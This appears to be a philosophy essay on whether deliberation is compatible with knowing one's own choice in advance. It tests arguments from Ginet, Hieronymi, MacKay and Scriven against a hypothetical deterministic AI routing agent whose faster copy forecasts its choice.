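# Deliberation, epistemic openness and self-prediction in deterministic AI agents

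## Deliberation, prediction and determinism

Deliberation is reasoning about which of several options to take, with the aim of deciding. A prediction is a belief about what someone will do, based on evidence and not on reasons for doing it. Most predictions concern other people, but a person can also ask what she is likely to do tomorrow while she is still deliberating about it. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether self-prediction and deliberation can interfere with each other. Many hold that nobody can deliberate about a choice while already knowing what they will choose, a thesis that Carl Ginet defended in 1962.

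The problem remains somewhat theoretical for human beings, since no one can predict a person's choices with certainty. But anyone with a second instance of a deterministic program can predict what the first will do by running the second on the same input. Deterministic AI agents therefore challenge the thesis, and they also raise the question of whether they deliberate at all.

### Deciding and predicting

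Suppose a player has a match tomorrow against a much stronger opponent. She looks at their past results and concludes that she will lose. Suppose instead that someone has offered her money to lose, and she decides to throw the match. In both cases she believes she will lose, but in the first she has predicted it and in the second she has decided it.

The example comes from Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026), which locates the difference in the reasons the player uses and the question they bear on. Past results bear on whether she *will* lose, which a bookmaker could answer from the same evidence. The bribe bears on whether *to* lose, which only she can settle. Since the same fact can bear on both questions, the difference lies in which question someone uses it to settle. A bookmaker who hears about the bribe will treat it as evidence that she will lose, while she treats it as a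 reason to lose.

A person cannot decide to do something just by predicting that she will do it. Hieronymi imagines a volunteer whose brain contains a chip through which neuroscientists can control her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She still has to decide to go. If the neuroscientists want her to walk intentionally, and not just to have her legs move, they must make her decide to walk, and she will decide by thinking about what is good about walking. Predictions can still influence decisions. The player might throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength.

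*A Deliberative Account of Causation* (Fernandes 2016) describes deliberation as a process that takes time and typically ends in a decision. The agent considers at least two options that she takes to be available and incompatible with each other. Deliberation differs from reasoning about what ought to happen because its conclusion is about what will happen. The player can conclude that she ought to refuse the money without intending to refuse it.

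### Determinism and two kinds of openness

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* similarly defines it as the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go afterwards. Writers on free will mostly use a logical version, in which complete statements of the laws and of the facts at one time together entail every truth about what happens later. The essay *What is Determinism?* rejects this version because it doesn't explicitly mention natural necessity. Which version is right seems to matter little for deliberation.

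It matters more to distinguish determinism from two related ideas, one of which is predictability. A world can be deterministic even if nobody in it can predict its future. In 1820 Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated determinism with an intelligence that knows every force and position in the universe and calculates the entire future from them, and his example has encouraged people to equate the two ideas ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later mathematical work showed that no intelligence embedded in a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's future, and the study of chaos suggests that even small parts of it may be impossible to predict.

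Determinism also differs from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does, and does not imply it. If the player throws the match, she loses because she threw it, even if the past made it inevitable that she would throw it.

A choice is *metaphysically open* when the past and the laws of nature leave more than one option possible. If determinism is true, no choice is metaphysically open. A choice is *epistemically open* to an agent when what the agent knows or takes as settled does not determine which option it will take. Epistemic openness is relative to a knower, so once a player has made her decision, it may be settled for her but still open for her opponent. A choice can be open in either sense without being open in the other. In a deterministic world, a person who has not made up her mind and has no information about what she will choose faces a choice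 that is epistemically but not metaphysically open. In an indeterministic world, someone may be quite sure what she will choose even though the past and the laws leave another option possible.

Fernandes adapts a stricter version of epistemic openness from the decision theorist Isaac Levi. Something is a *serious possibility* for an agent if her beliefs don't logically entail that it won't happen. But beliefs can entail far more than the believer has worked out, which matters a great deal for programs. If an agent has complete and correct beliefs about its own code and input, those beliefs entail its output, even if it is far from deriving that output. Its choice is then not epistemically open on a strict reading, though it is still open on a looser reading that counts only the conclusions the agent has actually drawn.

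A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent can have a credence of 0.9 that it will take one of its options and still not regard the matter as settled. An outcome can be open even when the agent's credence in it is zero. In Fernandes's example, a dart is equally likely to land at any of the infinitely many points on a line. The thrower has a credence of zero for each point, yet the thrower's beliefs rule none of them out. A deliberator's credence about an option it is currently choosing among is called an *option-credence*, and philosophers dispute whether a deliberator can coherently have one.

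A person can be uncertain about an outcome without being able to decide it. Hieronymi describes a patient whose genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. The patient can decide only how to plan around the outcome. When Hieronymi calls the future "open" to someone making a decision, she means that it depends on the decision, and she thinks a person can be certain of an outcome that depends on her in this way. This differs from epistemic openness, and some apparent disagreements about whether deliberators must regard the future as open may arise because people are using different senses of "open".

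### What makes an AI agent deterministic

A program is deterministic if the same code, input and random seed always give the same output. It is less obvious that current AI agents could be deterministic, since they have a reputation for giving a different answer each time.

Many of these agents are built around a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (called greedy decoding or "temperature zero") or draw at random. But the draw usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm in which a starting value, the seed, determines the whole sequence of numbers.

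Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent whose model assigns a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order, 0.202 to escalating the case, and the small remainder to two other actions. A decoder can lay these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and check where the generator's number falls. A draw of 0.5 selects looking up the order; a draw of 0.7 selects escalation. The same draw will always select the same action. In symbols,

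Y = D(P(· | S), R),

where S is the agent's state, P(· | S) the model's token probabilities given that state, D the decoding procedure, R the state of the generator and Y the output. Once the weights, the state, the decoder, the generator and the numerical behaviour of the machine are all in place, Y is a function of them, and chance has no further part in it.

Hydari and Iqbal use this to prove that a copy of an agent, meaning a second instance with the same program and weights, produces the same output as the original if both start with the same text and the same generator state, on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly. The two instances compute the same probabilities and receive the same random draw, so they select the same first token. After each instance appends that token, their texts are still equal and their generators have advanced by the same amount. The same reasoning therefore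 applies to the second token and, by induction, to every later one.

Deployed systems often fail this standard. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, because a server processes each request in a batch with others, and the batch size affects how the machine rounds its sums. This is an engineering problem, though. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts by using routines whose rounding does not depend on batch size. In a separate speed test, the better of two such set-ups took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each test sequence twice on its own as a control, and the model's top choice of token did not change in any valid run.

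Determinism in a program is a much more local affair than determinism in physics. To fix what a person will do a month from now, one would have to specify the state of everything within a light-month of her, because any of it might reach her in time. To fix what a program will do, one needs only its code, its weights, its seed and its input. Nor does the program's determinism require that physics be deterministic, since engineers build computers to give the same result whatever the individual particles do. (A stray particle might still flip a bit. In an indeterministic world this would leave the program's choice metaphysically open in a thin and uninteresting sense, and it is simplest to assume such accidents away.)

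### The routing agent

Suppose a delivery company's AI agent must choose whether a van crosses a river by bridge or by tunnel. At 8:00:00 the agent receives a file with the traffic counts, the tolls and the delivery deadline, and it needs 60 seconds to reason its way to a route. The company also has a copy of the agent on hardware ten times faster. The copy receives the same file at the same moment and finishes in 6 seconds. For the 54 seconds from 8:00:06 until 8:01:00, the answer already exists on one machine while the agent is still working towards it on the other.

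The example requires the fast machine to perform the same operations in the same order and with the same rounding, only sooner. A real copy on a different machine might well give a different answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models with greedy decoding on twelve configurations that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in batch size. At one common level of numerical precision, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. The file must also contain everything the agent will use. If the agent could look up live traffic at 8:00:40, or consult a clock, it would have information that the copy lacked.

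In the first set-up, a dispatcher reads the copy's answer at 8:00:06 and keeps this forecast sealed, so the agent does not learn it before it chooses. The agent may know that a forecast exists, provided that the copy's file contains the same information.

In the second case, the dispatcher discloses the forecast by passing the copy's answer to the agent while the agent is still reasoning. The copy produced its answer without this message, so the two no longer have the same input. A disclosed forecast that comes true even though the agent has seen it is a *fixed point*, and whether one must exist is a separate question.

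In the third set-up, which has no dispatcher, the agent's own program instructs it to start the fast copy, wait for its answer and read it before choosing a route. Any copy has the same program, so it has this instruction too.

"Reasons" and "chooses" are natural and convenient words for what the agent does here, but using them does not settle whether the machine deliberates during its 60 seconds in the sense in which the player deliberates about the bribe.

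### Three questions

Arguments about predictable agents tend to run together three questions that have quite different kinds of answer.

*Does deliberating require not knowing one's choice?* This question concerns deliberation in general, not just in AI agents. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, sets out two rival explanations of why a deliberator's evidence does not compel her decision. The first, which she builds from the work of Levi and Tomis Kapitan, appeals partly to ignorance, in that the deliberator's beliefs leave open how she will decide. The second, David Velleman's, does not appeal to ignorance. He takes a decision to be a belief that brings about its own truth, and he thinks a person is entitled to form any such belief, even when her total evidence guarantees that she will do something else. Hieronymi also denies that ignorance is necessary, because someone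 can be confident, on a trusted friend's word, that she will decide to adopt a child and still have the decision to make.

*Can a predictable agent be in that position, not knowing its own choice?* The answer depends largely on who can predict the choice, because the dispatcher may know it when the agent does not. What the agent can find out about itself depends on its program, its speed and the information it can access, so logic and experiment can make progress on this question in a way that they cannot on the first.

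*Is ignorance of one's own choice enough for genuine deliberation?* It is presumably not enough by itself, since a thermostat has no beliefs about whether it will turn the heating on in the next minute, and nobody takes this as a sign that it is deliberating. The agent must also grasp its options in some way, and reasons must play some role in its choice. People who agree on the first two questions may disagree sharply about what these further requirements are. For instance, one could accept that deliberators must be ignorant of their choices and that the routing agent is ignorant of its choice, but still hold that the agent is only carrying out a long calculation.

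## The argument that nobody can decide what they already know they will do

Someone who has just decided to go swimming tomorrow can say that she will go without studying her past behaviour. Other people have to ask her or watch what she does. Philosophers now call her kind of knowledge *practical knowledge*. In *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, Hampshire and Hart (1958) contrasted the certainty that comes from deciding with the certainty that comes from evidence. They also thought that the two exclude each other, so that a person who is still making up her mind cannot already be certain, on the evidence, of what she will do.

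When someone decides to swim, she seems to know that she will swim without needing evidence, which is odd. Hieronymi suggests that people are entitled by default to rely on their own agency. Until something shows otherwise, the swimmer may move straight from her reasons for swimming to the view that she will swim. Velleman, who takes decisions to be self-fulfilling beliefs, compares the decider to a doctor saying where a nurse will take a patient. The doctor may have conclusive evidence that they are going to one ward, but he would be right whichever ward he named, because the nurse goes wherever he says. Fernandes objects that this justifies at most holding such a belief once it has been formed, not forming it. On both Hieronymi's and Velleman's accounts, the knowledge comes with the decision, which leaves open whether the same person could have had it earlier, from evidence.

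### Ginet's argument

Carl Ginet thought not, and in *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962) he drew a surprising conclusion:

1. Nobody can know what they will decide before they decide it.
2. If decisions had causes, it would be possible for people to know what they will decide before they decide it.
3. So decisions do not have causes.

Step 1 is a claim about what deciding is, not about how badly people predict themselves. Ginet calls knowing what one will do before deciding it "conceptually impossible", in a passage quoted in Kapitan's *Can God Make up His Mind?* (1984). He argues that the point of deciding is to pass from uncertainty about what one will do to a kind of knowledge of it. Someone who already knows cannot make that passage, so whatever goes on in her head is not a decision.

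Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, thinks this defence confuses intending with believing. The two differ, either in their objects (the object of a belief is a statement, while the object of an intention is closer to a wish) or in the attitude a person takes to a shared object. Either way, a person can believe that she will swim and still lack the intention to. The volunteer with the chip in her brain was in this position before lunch. So deciding could have a point even for someone who learned nothing from it, because it would give her an intention.

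Richard Taylor gave a different argument for a similar thesis in *Deliberation and Foreknowledge* (1964). He thought a person can know what she is going to do only by inferring it or by deciding it. If she has decided, her deliberation is over, and if she has inferred it, she is presumably relying on facts that she takes to hold however her deliberation goes. Hunt replies that people also get beliefs about their own future acts from tea leaves, fortune tellers and hypnotists, and that a belief is enough to raise the problem even if it isn't knowledge.

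A more damaging reply is that an inference need not bypass the deliberation. A person may infer her choice partly from facts about how she weighs things up, and her conclusion then depends on her going on to do the weighing.

### Caused but not foreseen

Taylor also used his thesis to argue against determinism. In *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, Lee (2004) reconstructs the argument as follows: we can deliberate about what to do, but we could not if it were possible to know beforehand what we will do; determinism would make such knowledge possible, so determinism is false.

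The argument depends on what "possible to know" means and on who could know. When the dispatcher reads the copy's forecast and doesn't share it with the agent, the dispatcher knows which route the agent will choose, but the agent is as ignorant as before. The argument therefore works only if the deliberator herself could know what she will choose. Even then, it is hard to see why the mere possibility of knowing should prevent her from deliberating. A student can work through a problem whose answer is printed at the back of the book, as long as she doesn't look.

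Small (1988), in *Fatalism and Deliberation*, compares this reasoning with a clearly faulty argument that discoveries have no causes. The argument is that nobody can discover what is already known, but if discoveries had causes they would be predictable, so it would be possible to know something before anyone had discovered it. A chemist who predicted the full content of her own discovery would already have made it. At most this shows that she cannot foresee the discovery, which could still have causes.

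To put Ginet's step 2 more carefully, suppose that on Monday there are already sufficient causes for a woman to make a certain decision on Tuesday. If she learned all of them on Monday, she could infer what she would decide. And if those causes are sufficient, she would still make the decision after knowing it in advance, which is impossible by step 1.

But her ignorance may be one of the causes of her decision. If she learns on Monday what will cause it, her situation changes, and she may not make the same decision. So a decision can have causes even if the person making it cannot foresee it. Anyone who accepts step 1 has a particular reason to agree, because step 1 makes ignorance a condition of deciding.

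I therefore think step 2 fails, and so the conclusion about causes does too. But step 1, which is the one that matters for predictable agents, doesn't depend on step 2.

Philosophers of religion kept discussing the argument, since a God who knows the whole future would know all his own decisions in advance. *Omniscience and deliberation* (1984) also separates the two steps. It argues that if foreknowledge rules out deliberation, then God cannot deliberate, but that this does not show that human beings cannot. Hunt reports in *Omniprescient Agency* that many philosophers have found the principle behind step 1 "about as secure a truth as one is likely to find in this life". Pendergraft replies in *Against deliberation restrictions* that they should not have taken it for granted.

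### The search for a counterexample

Ginet's early critics included John Canfield (1962), J. W. Roxbee Cox (1963) and Michael Stocker (1968). Kapitan finds most of the objections to Ginet inconclusive. Some rely on the fact that we can foresee other people's decisions, but Ginet's claim was about a person's knowledge of her own. Others show only that someone can know how she would decide if certain conditions held. A third group involves weakness of will, as when a man knows that he will give in to temptation. Kapitan answers that such a man may already intend to give in while also intending to resist.

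Philip Quinn offered a more detailed case. Smith knows that if White invites him to a concert tomorrow morning, he will decide to go. He then learns that White will invite him, and infers that he will decide to go. Kapitan replies that Smith has probably already decided, at the latest when he draws the inference, and that he foresees only *rehearsing* the decision. Similarly, someone who decided last night to swim at nine may think "I'll swim at nine" again on waking, without deciding again.

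Kapitan finds Stocker's example the most promising. A man who hates winter sports is engaged to a woman who loves skiing. He knows that his tastes will come to resemble hers, so he knows that he will decide to go skiing next winter. Kapitan asks whether the man really knows that he will change, whether he already intends to ski because he is eager to please her, and whether what he foresees is a choice among options at all.

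These are fair questions, but if being sure of a future decision always counts as a sign that one has already made it, no case could refute Ginet, and his thesis starts to look like a stipulation about how to use the word "decide". It also seems strange to say that a man who currently hates skiing intends to ski, when he only expects to become someone who wants to.

Kapitan himself has doubts about the thesis. People can know things they are not attending to, and they sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs, so someone might wonder whether to go to a concert while a justified belief that she will go remains unnoticed in her memory. He also considers that a deliberator, if asked which option she will choose, would probably say she hasn't made up her mind yet. This suggests that a deliberator must believe she *has not yet decided*. Kapitan notes that something like Ginet's thesis is needed to conclude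 from this that she must believe she *does not yet know* what she will do.

### Impossible, irrational or pointless

Ginet says that nobody can decide what they already know they will do. Other writers seem to mean that such a decision would be irrational or pointless, and the three claims need different evidence. A single case of someone making one would refute Ginet's claim, but it would not show that the decision was rational or had a point.

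The charge that such a decision would be pointless usually rests on fatalism. As Hunt explains, someone who thinks an act is already necessary will see no use in forming an intention to do it, and someone who thinks it is impossible will expect the intention to have no effect. But "I will do it" doesn't imply "I have no alternative". It is necessarily true that if a person will swim, she will swim, though it doesn't follow that if she will swim, her swimming is necessary.

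Hunt's example of the mistake is a soldier in a foxhole who reasons that either there is a bullet with his name on it or there isn't, so keeping his head down is either useless or unnecessary. He overlooks the possibility that whether a bullet hits his head depends on whether he keeps it down. Hunt adds that one can spot the fallacy and fall for it again five minutes later, which may explain why Ginet's thesis seems so obvious.

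Irrationality is a more serious worry. White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), imagines a friend who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White sees a kind of bad faith in this, because the friend speculates about his own conduct when it is his to decide.

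The friend is certainly doing something wrong, but his mistake may not be that he predicts his own behavior. Hieronymi discusses another of White's characters, Pierre, who expects to betray a friend's secret eventually and so betrays it now, while he can gain from it. In a variant, Pierre reveals the secret now because he expects he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would do much more harm. Both Pierres make the same kind of prediction about themselves and act on it, but only the first seems to be behaving badly. This suggests that his fault lies in what he uses the prediction to excuse.

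### Certain but not impervious

Hieronymi's own argument starts with what she calls *happy cases*, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. Someone may be certain that she will marry her partner, and her best friend, who knows what she cares about and finds convincing, may be certain of it for the same reasons. She still has to decide, and it would be unreasonable of her not to.

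Hieronymi argues that people think the woman's certainty gets in the way of deciding because they confuse being certain of an outcome with thinking it *impervious* to one's decisions. Believing that a decision will make no difference makes it unreasonable, but being certain of the outcome does not. Death is both certain and impervious, so it makes sense to plan around it but not to decide whether to die someday. The patient's genetic illness is uncertain but just as impervious. The marriage is certain but not impervious. The woman is certain of it partly because she is certain how she will decide, and it would be absurd for her to plan around her wedding as she plans around her death.

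An opponent might say that a decision needs alternatives, so a person deciding whether to walk must regard the future as open, and she can't regard it as both open and certain. Hieronymi replies that this confuses two meanings of "open", because the future only has to depend on the person's decision and doesn't have to be uncertain to her. The person also doesn't have to take both answers seriously, since someone can settle whether twice two is four without considering that it might not be.

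The arithmetic example is of limited help, because a person who already knows that twice two is four isn't usually trying to work it out. The example may show that someone can *decide* without taking the alternative seriously, but deliberating involves weighing one option against another, which seems to require taking both seriously.

Hieronymi also anticipates a more troublesome reply, that the woman is certain only because she has already decided. By thinking about her reasons for marrying, she has made up her mind, so her certainty is practical knowledge. The reply extends to people who rely on their future resolve. Suppose a whistleblower agrees to testify because she is sure she will tell the truth. On this view, she is sure only that *if* she agrees, she will hold firm. Hieronymi concedes part of this, because if I predict my choice by considering the facts I would base it on, I may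 well end up making it.

Hieronymi therefore looks for a case in which the certainty comes from someone else's prediction. A woman's best friend, or her therapist, is confident that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts them and says, "Yes, I know I will." But she has not yet made this momentous decision, because she does not yet see the reasons as her friend predicts she will. According to the opponent, she must suspend her belief in the forecast before she can decide. Hieronymi thinks that she should instead become more confident that her friend was right as she comes to appreciate the reasons for adopting.

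In a second case, Hieronymi imagines paying the neuroscientists to make her decide to take a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning she loses her resolve and decides to stay on the couch, though she is still certain that they will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk."

This mostly answers the reply. The woman's certainty rests on her friend's word, and she could have it before thinking through any of her reasons. The opponent can still ask, as Kapitan did about the skier, whether she has secretly decided already. That is harder to claim in the 7:30 case, because just beforehand Hieronymi's current decision is to stay at home. One might doubt that a decision produced by a chip is really hers, but that doubt doesn't arise in the adoption case, and it would be odd if each counterexample failed for a different reason.

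The opponent could also say that a friend's word never justifies complete certainty. That is probably true, but Ginet's thesis was about knowledge, and people know plenty of things because a friend told them. Requiring absolute certainty would protect the thesis, but it would then apply to almost nobody.

The adoption case is a good reason to reject the claim of impossibility. The woman also meets the weaker of Kapitan's two conditions without meeting the stronger, since she believes that she has not yet decided but does not believe that she is ignorant of what she will do. Her deliberation is still somewhat unusual. She expects every argument against adopting to be outweighed, much as a student checking the proof of a known theorem expects every step to hold. The student can still check each step properly, or she can skip to the end because she already knows the result.

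Many philosophers would say that the woman is certain from one standpoint and undecided from another. Soteriou's *Determining the Future*, for instance, connects regarding the future as open with occupying a "deliberative standpoint". Hieronymi thinks the metaphor of standpoints adds nothing once we distinguish the question of whether she will adopt from the question of whether to adopt. Her friend's word bears on the first question, and she can believe it while the second is still unanswered.

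### When the copy tells the agent

Suppose that at 8:00:10 the dispatcher tells the routing agent that its copy has chosen the tunnel. The agent has records of many earlier mornings when it heard such a forecast and it came true, so it has good reason to believe this one.

The route still depends on the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning favoured the bridge, the van would cross by the bridge. The agent therefore has no reason to treat the tunnel as a fact to plan around, as it would a road closure. If it can have beliefs and make decisions at all, it is in much the same position as the woman whose friend predicts that she will adopt.

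What happens next depends on the program. One version might store the forecast, keep comparing tolls and traffic for the remaining 50 seconds, and then choose the tunnel based on that comparison. Hieronymi's argument fits this version well, because the agent's basis for predicting its choice is different from its basis for making it.

A different version of the routing agent might stop at once and choose the tunnel because it has learned that it will. It would resemble a time traveller described by the philosopher Gilbert Fulmer in 1980, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Thinking Ahead* (2023) reprints. James can't decide whether to marry Alice or Jane, so he visits the future, learns that he will choose Alice, and chooses her for that reason. Fulmer insists that James does make a decision. But James learns only that he chose Alice, so the trip doesn't let him compare the two marriages.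 The routing agent is better placed, because its copy did compare the two routes.

The opponent now has a new reason to say that the decision has already been made, because the copy has the same program, started from the same file and has finished. If the copy's choice counts as the agent's own, then the agent at 8:00:10 is like the swimmer on waking, and can only rehearse a decision it has already formed. However, the swimmer wakes up with her intention, while the agent has only a message about the tunnel, which could equally have come from a very good human forecaster. It seems more natural to say that the agent has a prediction and still has to choose a route. The company could send the van into the tunnel at 8:00:06 and switch the slower machine off, which would make the agent's remaining work redundant. But the fact that others don't need the agent's choice doesn't make it impossible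 for the agent to choose.

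## Predictions shown to the person they are about

When the dispatcher tells the routing agent which route its copy chose, he changes the situation he is forecasting, because the copy chose without being told. The forecast may still come true, as earlier ones did according to the agent's records, but it is not guaranteed to. Philosophers and scientists debated this problem from 1950 until the mid-1970s, mostly in relation to human brains. Some thought it showed how people could be free in a deterministic world.

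### Popper's predicting machine

Karl Popper began the discussion with *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), arguing that a machine obeying classical physics could not fully predict its own future. The machine would need a complete description of its present state, but storing that description would change the state it described. Updating the description would change the state again.

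Popper also used Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of the information it holds at that time. This argument is weaker, because a designer could make the computer print an error message whenever it is asked such a question, and the computer could easily predict that response.

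The first argument concerns complete self-description, which a machine often doesn't need to predict what it will do. A program can forecast that it will shut down at midnight by reading its own timer. But Popper thought the problem also affects predictions about others. According to Takács in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper held that once a system has information about its predictor, its behaviour depends partly on what the predictor does, so the predictor must also predict itself.

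### MacKay's argument

Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory and the brain, turned this into an argument about choice. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) traces the argument to a talk he gave in about 1952 to the Ratio Club, a London discussion group whose members included Alan Turing. MacKay imagined a woman who could inspect any part of her own brain. She could never see certain states of her visual system, because looking at them would change them, but someone else could describe them to her. The part of her brain that holds her beliefs raises a harder problem, because accepting a description of it would change it too.

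MacKay developed the argument in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) and in a 1967 lecture, *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe*. He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is as deterministic as clockwork and that any change in what someone believes involves a change in her brain. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Just before a woman chooses, a scientist obtains a complete description of her brain without disturbing her. It covers the part that holds her beliefs. From this description and the laws of nature, he calculates what she will do.
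2. She does not yet believe the description. If she came to believe it, her brain would change, and the description would no longer fit.
3. The scientist might allow for this by finding an adjusted description, one that will become accurate if she believes it. If she does believe it, she will be correct.
4. If she rejects the adjusted description, her brain will not be in the state it describes, so she will not be wrong to reject it.
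5. So there is no description of her brain, and no forecast based on one, that she would be right to believe and wrong to reject.

MacKay called a choice of this kind *logically indeterminate*. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) contrasts it with the date of an eclipse. Anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data is logically committed to the date. The woman has no such commitment about her own choice until she has made it, though afterwards she can agree that the scientist's original description was correct.

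MacKay's *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* contains an early version of the argument, in which someone chooses between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer who wants to tell her which she will choose must allow for the effect of telling her, then for the effect of having allowed for it, and so on without end. If he keeps quiet, he may predict her choice perfectly. MacKay did not think this would make her any less responsible, because she has the power to falsify the forecast and lacks only the opportunity. A sneeze that is far enough along, by contrast, will happen whatever anyone tells the person sneezing, and MacKay used this difference to separate involuntary acts from voluntary ones.

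Logical indeterminacy is supposed to be more than ignorance. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, distinguishes it from both indeterminacy in the world and lack of knowledge, and attributes people's sense of having alternatives to their not knowing how they will decide. An ignorant person lacks information that she would be right to accept if she had it. According to MacKay, no such information exists for the woman, so she isn't missing anything.

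### Objections to MacKay

Several critics disliked the idea that a forecast could be valid for onlookers but not for the person it was about. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans objected in the early 1970s that MacKay was asking too much of a true forecast, because he seemed to require it to stay true whatever that person heard or believed. No forecast of an event that depends on the person's beliefs could meet that requirement. Ordinary forecasts don't have to meet it either. For example, "The coast road will be clear at nine" may be true only because nobody has broadcast it.

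In 1971, J. W. N. Watkins agreed that free choices are indeterminate but wanted to say so without making truth relative to a person. In the notation that Takács takes from him, L stands for the laws, S for the chooser's state and P for her act. P follows from L and S. When she learns this, her state changes to S′, and a different act, P′, may follow from L and S′. Everyone, including the chooser, can accept both inferences, but the first no longer applies to her.

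This seems a clear improvement, but MacKay did not adopt it. Coghill reports that he conceded in reply that distant observers may be right to believe a prediction of her choice. He added that she would be deluding herself if she thought she could falsify their secret expectations. This is hard to reconcile with what he had said about porridge and prunes, where the chooser had that power.

William Hasker raised another objection in 1978. He imagined a forecast that includes the prediction that the chooser will believe it. If the forecast is accurate, she will believe it and it will come true. MacKay replied that it would still be false if she disbelieved it. Hasker answered that this made MacKay's thesis an empty tautology, because no forecast could then count against it. Coghill gives a more everyday example. A scientist who examined his brain before a hotel breakfast could predict that he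 would have the full English without beans. If the scientist told him this, he would believe it, because he would never have beans.

Coghill claims only that this forecast would be both believed and correct, but it may be a stronger objection to MacKay than that. If the man it describes distrusted the scientist and disbelieved the forecast, he would still leave the beans, so his disbelief would be wrong. The forecast therefore passes MacKay's test for unconditional assent, since believing it would be correct and disbelieving it would be incorrect.

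MacKay's argument goes wrong between steps 4 and 5. Any new belief changes the believer's brain, so a complete description of the brain is easily made false. But an act can stay the same through many changes in the brain, and a forecast of the act can be correct whether or not the person believes it. MacKay could answer that refusing the beans must then be involuntary, like a sneeze. That seems implausible, because the man is acting on his own tastes and would take the beans if he came to like them.

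Coghill's main objection is that MacKay commits a modal fallacy in treating the outcome as inevitable for the scientist but not for the woman. The fatalist's reasoning about the swimmer rested on the same confusion about necessity. Determinism implies that the woman's act follows necessarily from the state of her brain, but not that the act itself is necessary. Similarly, the routing agent will choose the tunnel given its file, but that choice is not necessary, because a different file could have led it to choose the bridge. So the woman's act is not, in the strict sense, inevitable for the scientist either.

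Coghill argues that MacKay's argument survives if one restates it in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. He thinks the restated argument establishes what MacKay wanted, along with a kind of freedom that includes alternative possibilities. But if the alternatives lie in other possible worlds, they seem to exist for the scientist as much as for the woman. It is then less clear how much the special position of her own beliefs adds to the argument.

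### Predictions that defeat themselves

MacKay asked whether a chooser must accept a forecast of her choice, and Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, asked whether anyone could make such a forecast. He called a chooser *contrapredictive* if she cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between her options. He also assumed that she knows everything the predictor knows about her and can work out what follows from it before she has to choose.

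Suppose a person wants to falsify any prediction of her choice and has all the information the predictor uses. If that information implied that she would take a particular option, she would work this out and take a different one. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a wrong prediction or none at all. His argument applies to forecasts kept from her as well as those she is shown, because she can reconstruct them. Scriven also thought it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way.

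David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed both parties could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, which depends on her calculation, while she has to work out what he will conclude. A powerful enough predictor might finish in time against any given chooser, and a powerful enough chooser might finish in time against any given predictor, but it doesn't follow that both can finish against each other. If the routing agent tried to defeat its copy by simulating it, the copy would be running the same program and trying to simulate the agent, so it's possible that neither would ever choose a route.

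Scriven's conclusion also goes further than his argument. He shows that a predictor cannot derive the chooser's choice if she can reproduce the predictor's reasoning. The choice might still follow from the information, and someone whose reasoning she could not reproduce might derive it. Scriven considers a third person who watches the other two, and replies that the chooser may want to defeat this person as well. But he admits that a chooser with n options can falsify at most n − 1 predictors. If the routing agent can take only the bridge or the tunnel, and one dispatcher tells it "bridge" and another tells it "tunnel", one of them will be right.

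In a simpler version, the predictor must reveal its prediction to the chooser, which removes the race between the two calculations. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) uses a box with a red light and a green light as the chooser. If the box receives the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Ismael calls this a *counterpredictive device*. Anyone could build one from deterministic parts, yet even Laplace's all-knowing intelligence could not give the box a correct prediction of what it will do.

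Ismael gives two explanations. The first is that determinism does not imply that anything inside the universe could have all the information it would need. In a Newtonian world, a predictor can collect any number of facts about the past and still be unable to rule out interference from something else, unless it also knows that it has all the facts. In special relativity, influences that had not yet reached the predictor when it made its prediction can reach the box before it flashes. The second explanation is that the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does, so the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction.

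With programs, only the second explanation matters much, since the dispatcher already has the code and the file. Ismael herself describes someone who writes a counterpredictive program and then tries to tell it what it will do. He can simulate the program, but the simulation needs the prediction he is trying to make as its input.

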